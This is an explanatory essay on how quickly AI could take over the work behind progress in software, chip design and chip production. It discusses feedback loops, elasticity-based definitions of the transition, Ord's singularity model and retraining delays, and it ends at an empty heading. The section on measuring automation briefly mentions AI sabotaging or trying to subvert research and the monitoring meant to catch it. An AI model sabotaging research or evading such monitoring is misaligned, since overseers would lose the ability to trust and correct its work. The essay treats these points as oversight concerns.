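# How sudden could the shift from human-driven to AI-driven progress in software, chip technology and chip production be?

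## The three sources of AI progress and the loops between them

Artificial intelligence (AI) improves when people write better software for it, design better chips for it to run on, or build more of those chips. An AI model is a large network of adjustable numbers. Its developer trains it by running huge amounts of text, code or images through the network and adjusting the numbers to improve the output. The result depends on both the method and the computing power, or compute, used.

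The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues) lists compute, algorithms and data as the inputs that drive progress in the most advanced systems. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, groups algorithms and data together as software and splits compute into the quality of chips and their number. This split is useful because different people work on software, chip technology and chip production.

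AI laboratories such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind do most of the software work. Their researchers devise training algorithms, filter and generate data, and improve finished models through further training or better tools (called post-training enhancements). Software also includes methods that let a model use extra compute while answering a question.

Better chips come from a chain of specialised companies. NVIDIA, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei design AI processors, and chips from all five appear in the sales database described in The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). TSMC, in Taiwan, develops the processes for manufacturing chips. ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print circuit patterns onto silicon with extreme ultraviolet light. Making more chips, by contrast, requires more factories, known as fabs, and therefore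 miners, hauliers, construction firms, equipment suppliers and plant staff. TSMC also runs fabs, so it contributes to making both better chips and more of them.

### How fast software and compute are growing

The research institute Epoch AI estimates in *Trends in AI* (2026) that the compute used to train frontier language models, the most capable of their time, has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of four to six. Developers achieved this by running more chips in parallel, training for longer and buying better chips.

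Some of that growth comes from longer training runs rather than better or more plentiful chips. Epoch AI estimates that training time has grown by about 1.4× a year, which leaves roughly 3.6× a year for everything else. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter, which reflects both better chips and more of them, has grown by 2.5× a year since 2024, down from about 6× in 2023. (The performance that a dollar of AI chips buys has risen by 49% a year since 2023.) The periods do not match exactly, but the gap between 3.6× and 2.5× is consistent with Epoch AI's observation that Anthropic and OpenAI have been able to expand their compute faster than the world as a whole.

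A laboratory can train a stronger model by acquiring a larger share of the world's chips, even if nobody improves a chip or builds a fab. But once the top laboratories hold most of the chips, their growth depends on how many new ones the fabs produce. Laboratories can also train models for longer, but Epoch AI estimates that runs beyond about nine months stop making economic sense, and that training runs will reach this limit around 2027.

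Software efficiency is harder to measure. Researchers usually define it by the training compute that a developer needs to reach a given level of capability: if better algorithms and data halve that amount, efficiency has doubled. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, placed 179 models on one capability scale by combining their scores on 38 benchmarks, the standard tests of the field. They then assumed that capability *C* depends on training compute *F* as follows:

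*C* = *k* ln *F* + *b*

Here *k* measures how much capability extra compute buys, and *b* measures the quality of the software. The estimate of *k*, 0.168, is an average over three generations of Meta's Llama models, each trained at several sizes with a single recipe. Among leading models *b* rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six. This result is very sensitive to *k*, though. Using only Llama 2 gives 4× a year, using only Llama 3.1 gives 20×, and the full range runs from 1×, meaning no progress, to 50×.

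Other estimates vary just as widely. Bengio and colleagues cite 2–6× a year. In Epoch AI's newsletter essay *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho gives a personal best guess of about 10×, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×, because he wants to include gains from post-training that most studies capture poorly. Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) pools four estimates to get 0.92 log points a year, or about 2.5×, but this figure relies more on the compute needed to run a model than to train one, so it is not quite the same quantity. "Several times a year" is a fair summary of these estimates, though any single number is a guess.

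A deeper difficulty is that the effects of software and compute are hard to separate. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) compared the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient with 10^15 arithmetic operations of training, and 26 times as efficient with 3 × 10^16. An invention of this kind becomes more valuable as compute grows, so some of what looks like steady software progress may be the delayed benefit of bigger training runs. If so, software would improve more slowly on a fixed stock of chips than the historical rates suggest. However, the experiments were small, and Ho points out that applying them to frontier models means extrapolating across five orders of magnitude.

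### Effective compute, with an example

Researchers put hardware and software on one scale by multiplying physical compute by the efficiency of the software that uses it. They call the product effective compute. Tadepalli uses the same term to mean the amount of AI research labour that a stock of chips can supply.

Training xAI's model Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 operations, the largest known run in Epoch AI's summary of its findings. Suppose that a year later a developer has the same chips but software six times as efficient. A run of the same size would now do what would have taken 3 × 10^27 operations with the old software, so effective compute has risen sixfold. If physical compute has also grown fivefold, effective compute has risen thirtyfold. Using Tadepalli's figure of 2.5× for software efficiency instead of 6×, the total rise would be 12.5-fold, and using Ho's figure of 10×, it would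 be fiftyfold. With a fixed stock of chips, software improving at 6× a year would need almost two years to produce the same thirtyfold rise.

The calculation uses the same efficiency gain at every scale, though the transformer comparison gives reason to doubt that the gain is constant. This method is still the most convenient way to compare a better algorithm with a better chip.

### Three loops

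People do most of this work today, with growing help from AI. As AI takes over, its work helps improve AI further. Forethought distinguishes three feedback loops through which this can happen.

In the **software loop**, AI does the laboratories' research and engineering. For example, an AI system might find a filter that removes useless text from the training data, test it on small models and adopt it. The next full model trains on the same chips as its predecessor but is more capable, and the laboratory uses that model to look for the next improvement. This loop includes every gain that does not come from more or better chips.

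In the **chip technology loop**, AI does the research and design work of companies such as NVIDIA, TSMC and ASML. For example, an AI system might design a processor that performs more operations per second. TSMC would make it in existing fabs, AI labs would train a stronger model on the new chips, and NVIDIA would use that model to design the next processor. The chips improve while the number of factories stays the same.

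The **chip production loop** also includes factories. In Forethought's central example, a hypothetical illustration of full automation, robots extract and transport the raw materials, build the fab and operate it. The extra chips go into training more and better AI, which designs better robots for the next fab.

Forethought calls the choice of three loops natural but somewhat arbitrary. Chip technology is the least uniform of the three. A fab can often start printing a new NVIDIA design without delay, but an improvement from ASML has no effect until someone builds and installs a machine that uses it. Chip production also varies, since assembling the last parts of a fab takes much less time than making the machines that make the machines inside it. Forethought doubts that each loop must move at the pace of its slowest part, because AI would take over the quick parts first and some slow ones,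 such as basic materials science, contribute little to current progress. That is a judgement about where progress comes from, and the essay offers no measurements to support it.

In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine able to surpass people in every intellectual activity would also surpass them at designing machines, so it could design a better one. He called the runaway improvement that would follow an "intelligence explosion".

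The classic version of Good's idea involves only software. Forethought adds that chip technology and chip production could still drive an intelligence explosion if software research could not sustain one on its own. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on software, partly because a laboratory can use an improved system for research almost immediately, while hardware gains typically take years of manufacturing and construction.

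### The claim that software would change most suddenly

On 17 March 2025 Forethought published a short companion piece, *How Suddenly will AI Accelerate the Pace of AI progress?* (2025), about the transition: the period in which the work behind progress passes from people to AI. Its central claim is that the transition could be most sudden and largest in software, followed by chip technology and then chip production. The reasons for the order are these:

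- Software work happens entirely on computers, covers a fairly narrow range of tasks and leaves plenty of data to learn from, and a better model can follow within months.
- Chip technology is also intellectual work, but its tasks are more varied and less well documented, and new technology still has to pass through a factory.
- Chip production is mostly physical and depends on fabs that take years to build.

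A separate argument supports the claim about size. Forethought estimated that a few hundred people do software research at the frontier laboratories, and supposed that AI could replace them with the equivalent of millions without waiting for new fabs. Chan and colleagues now refer to thousands of researchers at these companies, which makes the jump smaller but still enormous. Chip production has less to gain at first. By the time AI takes it over, laboratories may already be expanding their training compute very quickly by taking a larger share of existing chips, and it would be hard to raise that rate much further with new fabs.

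Forethought presents the piece as a rough research note, shared for feedback, and says it has lower confidence in the methods and conclusions. The reasoning rests mostly on the nature of the tasks, and the numbers come from speculative estimates and interviews about chip design. The claim is about the *potential* for a sudden transition, so a gradual handover in software would not by itself refute it. Evidence on how far automation has gone in each area, and on what is holding it back, is a better test. Forethought also allows for an exception to its order. A large and rapid gain from software could produce AI able to automate the other two areas quickly, so their transitions might be sudden too.

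### Five separate questions

"How fast will it go?" covers several different questions, and Forethought separates five of them:

- **Suddenness:** how many months or years does the transition take?
- **Initial speed-up:** how much faster is progress just after the transition than just before it?
- **Acceleration:** does progress keep getting faster after that?
- **Peak rate:** how fast could progress eventually become?
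- **Plateau:** how far can progress go before it runs into effective physical limits?

The length of a transition and the size of the speed-up can vary independently. AI might take over an area in six months but only double its rate of progress, because experiments still take time. Another area might take twenty years to shift from humans to AI and then accelerate for decades. Forethought thinks a transition could take anywhere from months to decades, and could speed up progress by anywhere from 2× to 100× over its course.

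Acceleration depends on whether doubling the research effort more than doubles the result. *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) examines this question. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* gives rough odds of each loop running by itself and estimates how far each could raise effective compute.

| Loop | Forethought's ranking for suddenness | Chance that progress accelerates | Room for growth, in orders of magnitude |
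|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Most sudden | about 50% | about 12 |
| Chip technology | In between | about 65% | about 6 |
| Chip production | Least sudden | about 80% | about 5, using energy captured on Earth |

Forethought calls these numbers very rough, and the odds leave out human obstacles such as regulation and conflict. Even so, the order for acceleration is the reverse of the order for suddenness. Chip production would be slow to start, but robots that can build more robots and fabs have an obvious way to keep doubling, whereas software research may run short of good ideas. Forethought is more tentative still about the peak rate, but finds it conceivable that effective compute could eventually double about once a day, compared with roughly every three months in the years before 2025.

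## What counts as a sudden transition

Forethought uses elasticity to define when a transition begins and ends, and therefore how long it lasts. Elasticity is the percentage by which an output rises when one input rises by 1% and the others stay the same. Suppose a laboratory employs 1,000 researchers and runs 100,000 AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. Adding 10 researchers, a 1% increase, would raise its research output by 0.6%, so the elasticity of research output to human labour is 0.6. Adding 1,000 agents, also a 1% increase, would raise output by 0.2%, so its elasticity to AI is 0.2.

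By Forethought's measure, the transition begins when the elasticity to AI exceeds one tenth of the elasticity to human labour, and ends when it exceeds nine tenths. The imaginary laboratory, where the ratio is one third, is partway through. Forethought calls the cut-offs arbitrary, but the idea behind them is sound. Elasticity depends on how much AI adds to progress, so an AI system that does many trivial tasks raises it only a little.

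### Where the transition ends

Forethought's wording leaves the end point unclear, as a standard formula from economics shows. The essay contains no worked example, so the formula and numbers here are only an illustration. Let *H* be the amount of human labour, *A* the amount of AI labour and *f* the share of tasks that AI does, with every task equally important:

research output = *H*^(1−*f*) × *A*^*f*

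The elasticity to AI is then *f*, and the elasticity to human labour is 1 − *f*. Their ratio, *f*/(1 − *f*), reaches 0.1 when *f* is 9% and 0.9 when *f* is 47%. Read literally, Forethought's definition puts the end of the transition at a point where people still contribute slightly more than AI.

That sits badly with the rest of the essay, which describes the period after the transition as one in which AI does almost all the work. Forethought may instead have meant AI's share of the two elasticities added together. On that reading, the transition runs from *f* = 10% to *f* = 90%, where the elasticity to AI is nine times the elasticity to human labour. The choice roughly doubles the length of a steady transition and can matter far more for an uneven one:

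| How AI's share of tasks grows | Literal wording (9% to 47%) | Share of the total (10% to 90%) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percentage points a year | 3.8 years | 8.0 years |
| An S-curve on which *f*/(1 − *f*) doubles every year | 3.2 years | 6.3 years |
| 40 points a year up to 50%, then 5 points a year | 1.0 year | 9.0 years |
| 8 points a year up to 50%, then 40 points a year | 4.8 years | 6.0 years |

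The fast start in the third row is more sudden than the slow start in the fourth under the literal wording, but less sudden when measured by share of the total. Forethought's ranking of software, chip technology and chip production could therefore depend on the definition. For example, AI might take over coding quickly but decisions about research direction slowly. The range from 10% to 90% is the better choice because it includes the hard-to-automate tasks near the end.

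Research also needs compute for experiments, so the elasticities to people and AI need not add up to one, but this does not change the ratio between them. If they add up to 0.5, for example, then at *f* = 90% the elasticity is 0.45 for AI and 0.05 for people, which is still nine to one.

### Estimating elasticity from spending

Few laboratories would change their staff by 1% just to measure the effect. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, offer an indirect way to estimate it. A laboratory that wants the most research for its money will adjust its budget until the last dollar spent on each input buys the same amount of progress. An input's elasticity then equals its share of spending.

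Suppose a laboratory pays its researchers $1 billion a year and spends $100 million on running AI for research. Adding 1% more AI costs a tenth as much as adding 1% more researchers. If the last dollar spent on each is equally productive, 1% more AI also adds a tenth as much progress, and the transition is just beginning. If researchers' pay stayed the same, the transition would reach its literal end point at $900 million of AI spending. AI would make up 90% of combined spending at $9 billion.

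Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on what laboratories spend on running AI for research. The method also relies on managers knowing what each input is worth. If they misjudge it, the budget reflects what they believe AI contributes, which may differ from what it actually contributes.

Spending at least measures what companies use AI for, rather than what it could do. Cunningham and colleagues call research automatable once AI can make improvements at least as good as those of human researchers at the same cost. They add that companies might still employ people after that point because adoption is slow or regulation requires it, so AI may take over the work well after it becomes able to do it.

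### Other ways to measure the change

In the formula above, AI's share of tasks equals its share of the total elasticity only because every task matters equally and plentiful AI labour can make up for scarce human labour. In a real laboratory, it is unclear how to count the work. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* (2026), a post by the AI safety research group Redwood Research, notes that people may spend much of their time learning enough to instruct AI. Whether that time counts as part of the AI's work is a matter of definition. A reader of the group's blog objected that counting the share of work also ignores how AI changes the work a company does. If cheap agents lead a laboratory to run a thousand experiments of little value, AI's share of the work jumps while progress hardly changes.

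The share of code that AI writes is easier to count, and laboratories publish it, but it has the same weakness. Redwood Research guesses that engineers' productivity would rise less than twofold even if AI wrote 90% of the code, because AI makes low-value code so easy to produce. Writing code is also only part of research. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides AI research into choosing ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. In a chip factory, the share of code written by AI would be a very poor measure of who does the work.

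A research speed multiplier compares the progress that people make with AI to the progress they would make without it. Redwood Research distinguishes several versions:

- **Serial labour acceleration** is how many times faster all the staff would need to work, without AI, to match what the company achieves with it.
- **Parallel labour acceleration** is how many times larger the staff would need to be, again without AI.
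- **Current-work acceleration** is how many times longer last week's work would have taken without AI.

A company gains much less from four times as many people than from the same people working four times as fast, because extra researchers may duplicate one another's work and some problems are hard to divide. Even if its people worked four times as fast, AI progress would not be four times as fast, because compute for experiments would stay the same. Redwood Research accounts for this by raising four to the power 0.55, which gives a speed-up of about 2.15× for research on algorithms. It attributes only two thirds of AI progress to algorithms and the rest to larger training runs, which faster staff do not affect, so the overall speed-up is ⅔ × 2.15 + ⅓, or about 1.75×.

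The exponent is a guess, and Redwood Research also finds 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible, which would give about 1.3× and 2.1×. Estimates of what it would take to double the pace of AI progress differ even more. Redwood Research puts the serial acceleration needed at about 5× and says a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, implies about 8×. Anthropic's statement about its model Claude Mythos Preview implies roughly 40×, ten times the productivity gain in its staff survey. Redwood Research suspects that the survey measured something looser than serial acceleration, so the three numbers may not measure the same thing.

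AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast*, part of a scenario published in 2025, combines a speed multiplier with milestones in AI's abilities. It assigns a multiplier of 250 to a "superintelligent AI researcher", vastly better than the best human, and 2,000 to an AI system much better than the best human at every cognitive task. It estimates that people alone would need 19 years, with an 80% interval from 2.3 to 380, to get from the previous milestone to the superintelligent researcher. The multiplier at the start of that step is 25, which would cut 19 years to about nine months. The paper forecasts how quickly AI's abilities would grow but doesn't give a date for when companies would hand over the work.

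Progress can also speed up for reasons unrelated to a handover. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index of AI capabilities began rising 90% faster in April 2024. The speedup roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and with more use of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. The index does not measure whether people or AI developed these methods.

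The size of an acceleration also depends on where an analyst places the break in the trend. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* (2026) discusses Anthropic's own figures for Claude Mythos Preview. Progress becomes 1.86 times as fast as before if the break is placed at the earlier model Opus 4.5, and 4.28 times as fast if it is placed at Opus 4.6. The index can also change. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November 2026 report on moving it to a Bayesian statistical model.

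In a pilot forecasting study, METR (2025), an organisation that tests AI systems, defined a "3X acceleration" by the growth rate of effective compute rather than by capability scores. This definition is closer to the inputs of AI progress, but effective compute can also grow faster because a company buys more chips.

### Four hard cases

**A company replaces its whole research staff in a week, and progress continues at the same pace.** This could happen if AI exactly matched the people it replaced, or if progress was already limited by how long experiments take. The transition is extremely sudden, but the initial speed-up is 1× (no speed-up), so a capability index would show nothing unusual. The change would still matter because a company with fewer researchers has fewer people to check AI's work, as Chan, Padarath and colleagues point out.

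**AI takes over tasks slowly, and then progress suddenly speeds up.** Over ten years, AI might take over every research task except one that all the others depend on, such as setting the overall direction. Chan, Padarath and colleagues warn that automating that final task could speed up progress dramatically while barely changing the measures of automation. Measured by the number of tasks automated, the transition would have been gradual and would have ended before progress sped up.

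Measuring elasticity leads to a different answer if the remaining human task is a strict bottleneck. Adding more agents achieves nothing while the existing ones are waiting for people to make decisions, so the elasticity to AI stays close to zero even if AI does 99% of the tasks. The transition is sudden because the elasticity to AI jumps, and the elasticity to human labour collapses, once AI can do the final task. The formula with *H* and *A* doesn't capture this because it treats extra agents as able to make up for a shortage of people. Elasticity is a better guide than a count of tasks in this case, provided that the estimate allows for bottlenecks.

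**Progress speeds up suddenly inside one company.** Suppose a company does a tenth of the industry's research, and AI accounts for 90% of its total elasticity, compared with 5% in the rest of the industry. The industry average, weighted by research output, is then only 13.5%, so the industry has barely begun its transition even though the company has completed its own.

Outsiders might not notice either. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) argues that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that measuring this requires evidence from inside the companies. Chan, Winter and colleagues similarly argue that companies use the relevant systems internally first, so extensive automation could happen out of public view. A leap might then appear on a public index only when a company releases a model, months after the company changed how it works.

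**The elasticity of output to AI needs to appear alongside AI's share of the combined elasticity to AI and people.** Otherwise, a minor change in a highly automated plant could look as important as a takeover of software research. Chip plants have long used machines without AI to move wafers, the silicon discs from which chips are cut. Suppose a plant relies so heavily on machines following fixed programs that output has an elasticity of only 0.05 to human labour. If AI takes over nine tenths of the remaining human contribution, the elasticity to AI becomes 0.045 and the elasticity to people falls to 0.005. AI's share is then 90%, so the transition counts as complete, even though AI contributes little to output. Replacing the fixed programs with AI would give AI a much larger role, but it would not count towards the transition because no work would pass from people to AI.

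### Proposals for measuring automation

Chan, Padarath and colleagues propose 14 metrics for AI research. Seven of them could help to date a transition:

| What to measure | Possible sign of a handover | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' time, recorded by software | Less coding and experimenting, more instructing and checking AI | Priorities also change, and software misses thinking away from the screen |
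| Where compute goes | A larger share runs AI for internal research | Customer demand also affects the split |
| Compute as a share of research spending | It rises relative to pay | Larger training runs also raise it |
| Number of researchers and spread of their performance | Fewer people, with wider gaps between them | Numbers may grow while people remain a bottleneck |
| AI's part in major decisions | AI supplies more of the options and recommendations | Staff have to judge how much AI mattered |
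| What AI may do without approval | The list of permitted actions grows | Practice may differ from written rules |
| Compute needed for a given test score | It falls faster each year | AI's work is only one possible cause |

The other seven include tests of AI on research tasks and staff surveys about productivity. One would compare the performance of AI alone, people alone and mixed teams. If the mixed teams do best, people are still contributing something. The remaining four concern oversight: how AI behaves in tests of misconduct, how often monitoring catches deliberate sabotage, how many defects AI's work contains, and how often AI tries to subvert real research.

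Compute's share of spending comes closest to the elasticity measure, but it combines the cost of running AI researchers with the cost of experiments and training. Cunningham and colleagues ask laboratories to publish these two costs separately, along with spending on people and data. They also suggest getting rough estimates of elasticity by asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

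Nearly all of these proposals concern AI laboratories. Chan, Padarath and colleagues mention a variant that suits chip production better, the economist Philip Trammell's measure of how far a process could sustain itself without human labour anywhere in its supply chain. For a fab, that labour would include mining its materials and building its machines.

Most of the 14 metrics record automation only after it has happened, and companies would collect most of the data. A company might understate its use of AI for fear of government intervention, so Chan, Padarath and colleagues want independent organisations to check the results. Chan, Winter and colleagues recommend that policymakers consider requiring standardised reports to governments and outside auditors. The reports could include the fraction of research contributions that AI produces and the pace of efficiency gains.

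Anthropic and OpenAI already publish some measurements of this kind. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), neither has said what values would trigger limits on automation. Their safety policies contain thresholds, but in different terms. Anthropic's threshold is two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate compressed into one year. OpenAI's "High" threshold is a model that helps as much as giving each of its researchers a very capable mid-career engineer, relative to 2024. A laboratory could cross OpenAI's threshold while people still did most of the research, or cross Anthropic's while one human task still held back much faster progress.

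## How long each loop takes to go round

AI can finish a piece of research in an afternoon, but the result helps with further research only once somebody has built it into a working system. A loop's time lag is the time between AI making an improvement and that improvement leading to better AI. Forethought argues that these lags make an extremely sudden change unlikely in any area. In software, the main lag is training a new leading model, which takes about three months. Fine-tuning, or training an existing model a little further on selected examples, takes much less time. Companies need many months to fit new chip technology into their factories and make a stock of chips, and years to build a new factory.

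Short lags matter because gains compound. Suppose that every turn of a loop doubles AI's capability. After three years, the length of a turn makes an enormous difference:

| Time per turn | Turns in three years | Total gain | Gain per turn needed to match the three-month loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 12 | 4,096-fold | 2-fold |
| 1 year | 3 | 8-fold | 16-fold |
| 3 years | 1 | 2-fold | 4,096-fold |

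Assuming that every turn brings equal gains probably favours software. A new generation of chips may bring more than a new training method does, and later turns may bring less than earlier ones as good ideas run out. Very short turns can also bring very little. Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, trains its Composer model on the behaviour of real users and produces a new version every five hours. According to a summary on the developer site daily.dev, this training led users to keep 2.28% more of the model's edits and to send 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. A five-hour loop would turn more than 5,000 times in three years, so it isn't plausible that each turn would bring a doubling. Cursor's process also counts as a software loop only to the extent that Composer helps to develop its own successor.

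### Ord's model of a feedback loop

Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, examined how the length of a turn limits the growth that a loop can produce. Ord, a researcher at Oxford University, starts from an equation that economists often use:

dA/dt = *k* *A*^*r*

Here *A* is some measure of AI's capability, *t* is time and *k* is a constant. The exponent *r* sets how strongly existing capability feeds further progress. (Other papers use *r* for the returns to research effort, a different quantity that also has its threshold at 1.)

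- If *r* is between 0 and 1, capability grows faster than a straight line but slower than an exponential. At *r* = ½ it grows with the square of time.
- If *r* is exactly 1, growth is exponential, so capability doubles at regular intervals.
- If *r* is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before, and capability passes every finite level before a definite date. Mathematicians call this a singularity.

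With *r* = 2, *k* = 1 and a starting capability of 1, the solution is *A* = 1/(1 − *t*), which goes to infinity at *t* = 1.

The equation assumes that every gain in capability immediately speeds up research. Real loops move in steps, because a better training method doesn't help until a model has been trained with it. Ord therefore replaces the smooth equation with one in which capability rises only at the end of each turn of the loop. In the same example, each turn adds *A*² to *A*, so capability goes from 1 to 2, then to 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. Growth keeps accelerating, but capability never becomes infinite, because a finite number of finite steps gives a finite total.

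Growth without limit by a fixed date would need infinitely many turns of the loop before that date, so the turns would have to shorten fast enough for their total time to stay finite. If the first turn takes a year and each later turn takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many fit into two years. But if the turns take a year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter of a year and so on, the total time grows without bound.

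Ord calls the length of a turn its generation time, and his theorem sets two conditions for a singularity. The generation times must add up to a finite total, and the gains in capability must add up to an infinite one. If the *n*th turn takes 1/*n* of a year, the total time is infinite, so there is no singularity even if each turn multiplies capability by 2^*A*. Shortening the *n*th turn to 1/*n*^1.01 of a year makes the total finite, and a gain of only 1/*n* per turn is then enough.

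Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can come arbitrarily close to zero. He takes an example from Ray Solomonoff's 1985 work, in which AI researchers run on computers that they make faster. The first doubling of speed takes two years, the next takes one year, the next six months, and so on, so the speed becomes infinite after four years. If no doubling could take less than three months, the computers would instead be 32 times as fast after four years, and their speed would then rise 16-fold a year.

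The theorem therefore excludes one extreme curve while leaving room for very fast progress. Ord points out that even a constant tenfold speed-up, with no acceleration at all, would deliver a decade's worth of human-paced progress every year. He finds the following sequence plausible, and numbers its phases from zero:

- **Phase 0:** people do the research, and capability grows exponentially at a human pace.
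- **Phase 1:** AI does more and more of the work. Turns become shorter, so the growth rate itself climbs.
- **Phase 2:** turns reach their minimum length. Fully automated research continues along a faster exponential.
- **Phase 3:** capability approaches some limit and levels off.

This sequence assumes that each turn raises capability by the same proportion. If that proportion is 50%, capability grows by a factor of 1.5 a year when each turn takes a year, about 5 when it takes three months, and about 130 when it takes a month. The transition would fall within phase 1. Ord doesn't estimate how long that phase would last, and his paper contains no new measurements of real laboratories.

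Outsiders would find it hard to tell which curve AI was following. Growth of 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after looks explosive, but it would not lead to a singularity if the pattern continued. The shape of the curve also depends on the scale used. Progress in computer chess has been roughly linear in Elo ratings, the standard measure of playing strength, but exponential in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Ord suggests requiring frontier laboratories to report their generation times, which would at least show whether turns of the loop were getting shorter.

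### How long a turn of the software loop takes

For several years, a frontier training run has typically taken about three months. Leaked data analysed by the research firm SemiAnalysis, described in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, suggest that OpenAI trained GPT-4 for 90 to 100 days. In September 2026, Chan and colleagues still put the length of a long run at three months or more.

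Training runs have been getting longer. Epoch AI reported in July 2025 that their length had grown by 1.4× a year (90% interval 1.3× to 1.5×), based on 38 language models released since 2020, each among the five largest of its time. Epoch also explains why this cannot go on for long. A developer that wants the best possible model by a certain date can start early and train for longer, or wait for better algorithms and chips. If these improve at a combined rate *g*, the effective training from a run of length *T* is proportional to *T* × e^(−*gT*), which is greatest when *T* = 1/*g*.

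Epoch AI's central estimates are that algorithms improve 3× a year and the computing power a dollar buys grows 1.35× a year. This gives *g* = ln 3 + ln 1.35, or about 1.4, and a longest sensible run of 8.6 months. That matches Epoch AI's own result, which has an interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months. The interval for when actual runs reach this limit is August 2025 to September 2029.

By the same formula, runs should get shorter if AI speeds up research. If algorithms improved ten times as fast, the longest sensible run would fall to about one month. A laboratory that spent three months on a run would finish with a worse model than a rival that waited two months for better algorithms and then trained for one. Laboratories therefore partly choose the lag in the software loop, and the best choice depends on how fast everything else is progressing.

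The training run is also only part of each loop. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* describes what comes before it: experiments at various scales, synthetic data generation, and whole models that the company never releases. A finished idea may then have to wait for the next run. If a laboratory starts a three-month run every three months, an idea that arrives at a random moment waits an average of six weeks for a run to start and three months for it to finish, an average lag of four and a half months. If the laboratory starts such a run only once a year, the average lag is nine months. With yearly runs, the software loop would be hardly faster than the one-year loop in the table above.

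### The retraining objection

One possible objection is that the software loop cannot run away because each new generation of AI takes months to train. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), another rough research note, addresses this objection in two ways.

The simpler analysis treats each turn of the loop as two steps, improving the software and retraining the model. Forethought's rough median estimate is that, after full automation and without retraining, software efficiency would have to double about five times before the pace of progress doubled. To double the pace of the whole turn, a laboratory must also halve the retraining time. It can do this by using one more doubling of efficiency to train an equally capable model with half the compute, instead of a better model with the same compute. The pace then doubles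 after six doublings instead of five, so acceleration takes about 20% longer. Retraining has a much larger effect in a more extreme case where one doubling would otherwise have been enough, because it raises the number to two.

All of this assumes that laboratories can spread training over enough chips to finish it faster, and that they can keep halving the time retraining takes. Ord expects that time to reach a minimum, after which each loop could no longer shorten in step with faster research. Progress could still be very quick, but it would not accelerate as Forethought's calculation implies.

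Forethought's other analysis is a spreadsheet that simulates what happens after AI takes over all software research. The main version starts with an AI model that took 100 days to train, and with software improving about ten times as fast as it did in early 2025. Half of the compute then goes to research on algorithms and half to further training. The table shows how many months software efficiency takes to reach infinity in the simulation, where infinity stands for some real limit.

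| Doublings of software needed to double its pace | Time for the first doubling, with AI labour held fixed | Without retraining | With retraining, initial run of 100 days | With retraining, initial run of 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 1.4 months | 8 months | 27 months | 16 months |
| 3 | 1.2 months | 5 months | 16 months | 10 months |
| 1.5 | 0.5 months | 1.3 months | 4.6 months | 3.2 months |

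Retraining makes the process about three times as long when the initial run takes 100 days, and about twice as long when it takes 30. Both effects are far larger than the simpler analysis's 20% because that analysis assumes laboratories shorten their runs gradually as progress speeds up, while in the spreadsheet full automation arrives when runs are still long. The more sudden the handover of research to AI, the more retraining would slow the progress that followed.

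The spreadsheet probably understates the delay. It assumes that new training adds to what the existing model has already received, but a laboratory that retrains from scratch also has to repeat the earlier training. On the other hand, the spreadsheet leaves out most of the improvements a laboratory can make without a new training run.

### Improving a model without retraining it

Some post-training enhancements take a day to put in place and test. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* cites an Epoch AI estimate that selected enhancements are equivalent to a 5- to 30-fold increase in effective compute. If software efficiency rises sixfold a year, that equals eleven months to almost two years of ordinary progress.

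A recent case shows how much a model can improve without a new base model. Cursor built Composer 2.5 on the same base model as Composer 2, Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese company Moonshot, and describes the new version as substantially more intelligent. The gains came from more training, harder tasks and new learning methods. DeepLearning.AI's *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* adds that Composer 2 came out only in March 2026 and that its successor rivals Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 at a fraction of their price. However, the comparison covers coding, and catching up with the leaders in one field does not push the frontier forward. Cursor also relied on the time and compute Moonshot had already spent training the base model.

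Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far repeated post-training can go, so a laboratory may still need new base models to keep making such gains. Ord is more doubtful about the shortest loops, in which an AI agent redesigns its own scaffold, the program that gives it tools and instructions. An agent can do this in seconds, but the scaffold is a tiny part of what makes AI good at research, so he expects the gains to run out quickly if the model inside stays the same.

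Reducing the compute a model needs to run also avoids retraining, and lets a laboratory run more AI workers on the same chips. Tadepalli points out that extra copies can do more of the tasks AI already performs but not the remaining ones, which eventually limit overall progress. The laboratory then needs a more capable model. Post-training may supply one for a while, but after that the laboratory must again wait for training runs.

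### A long lag can follow a quick handover

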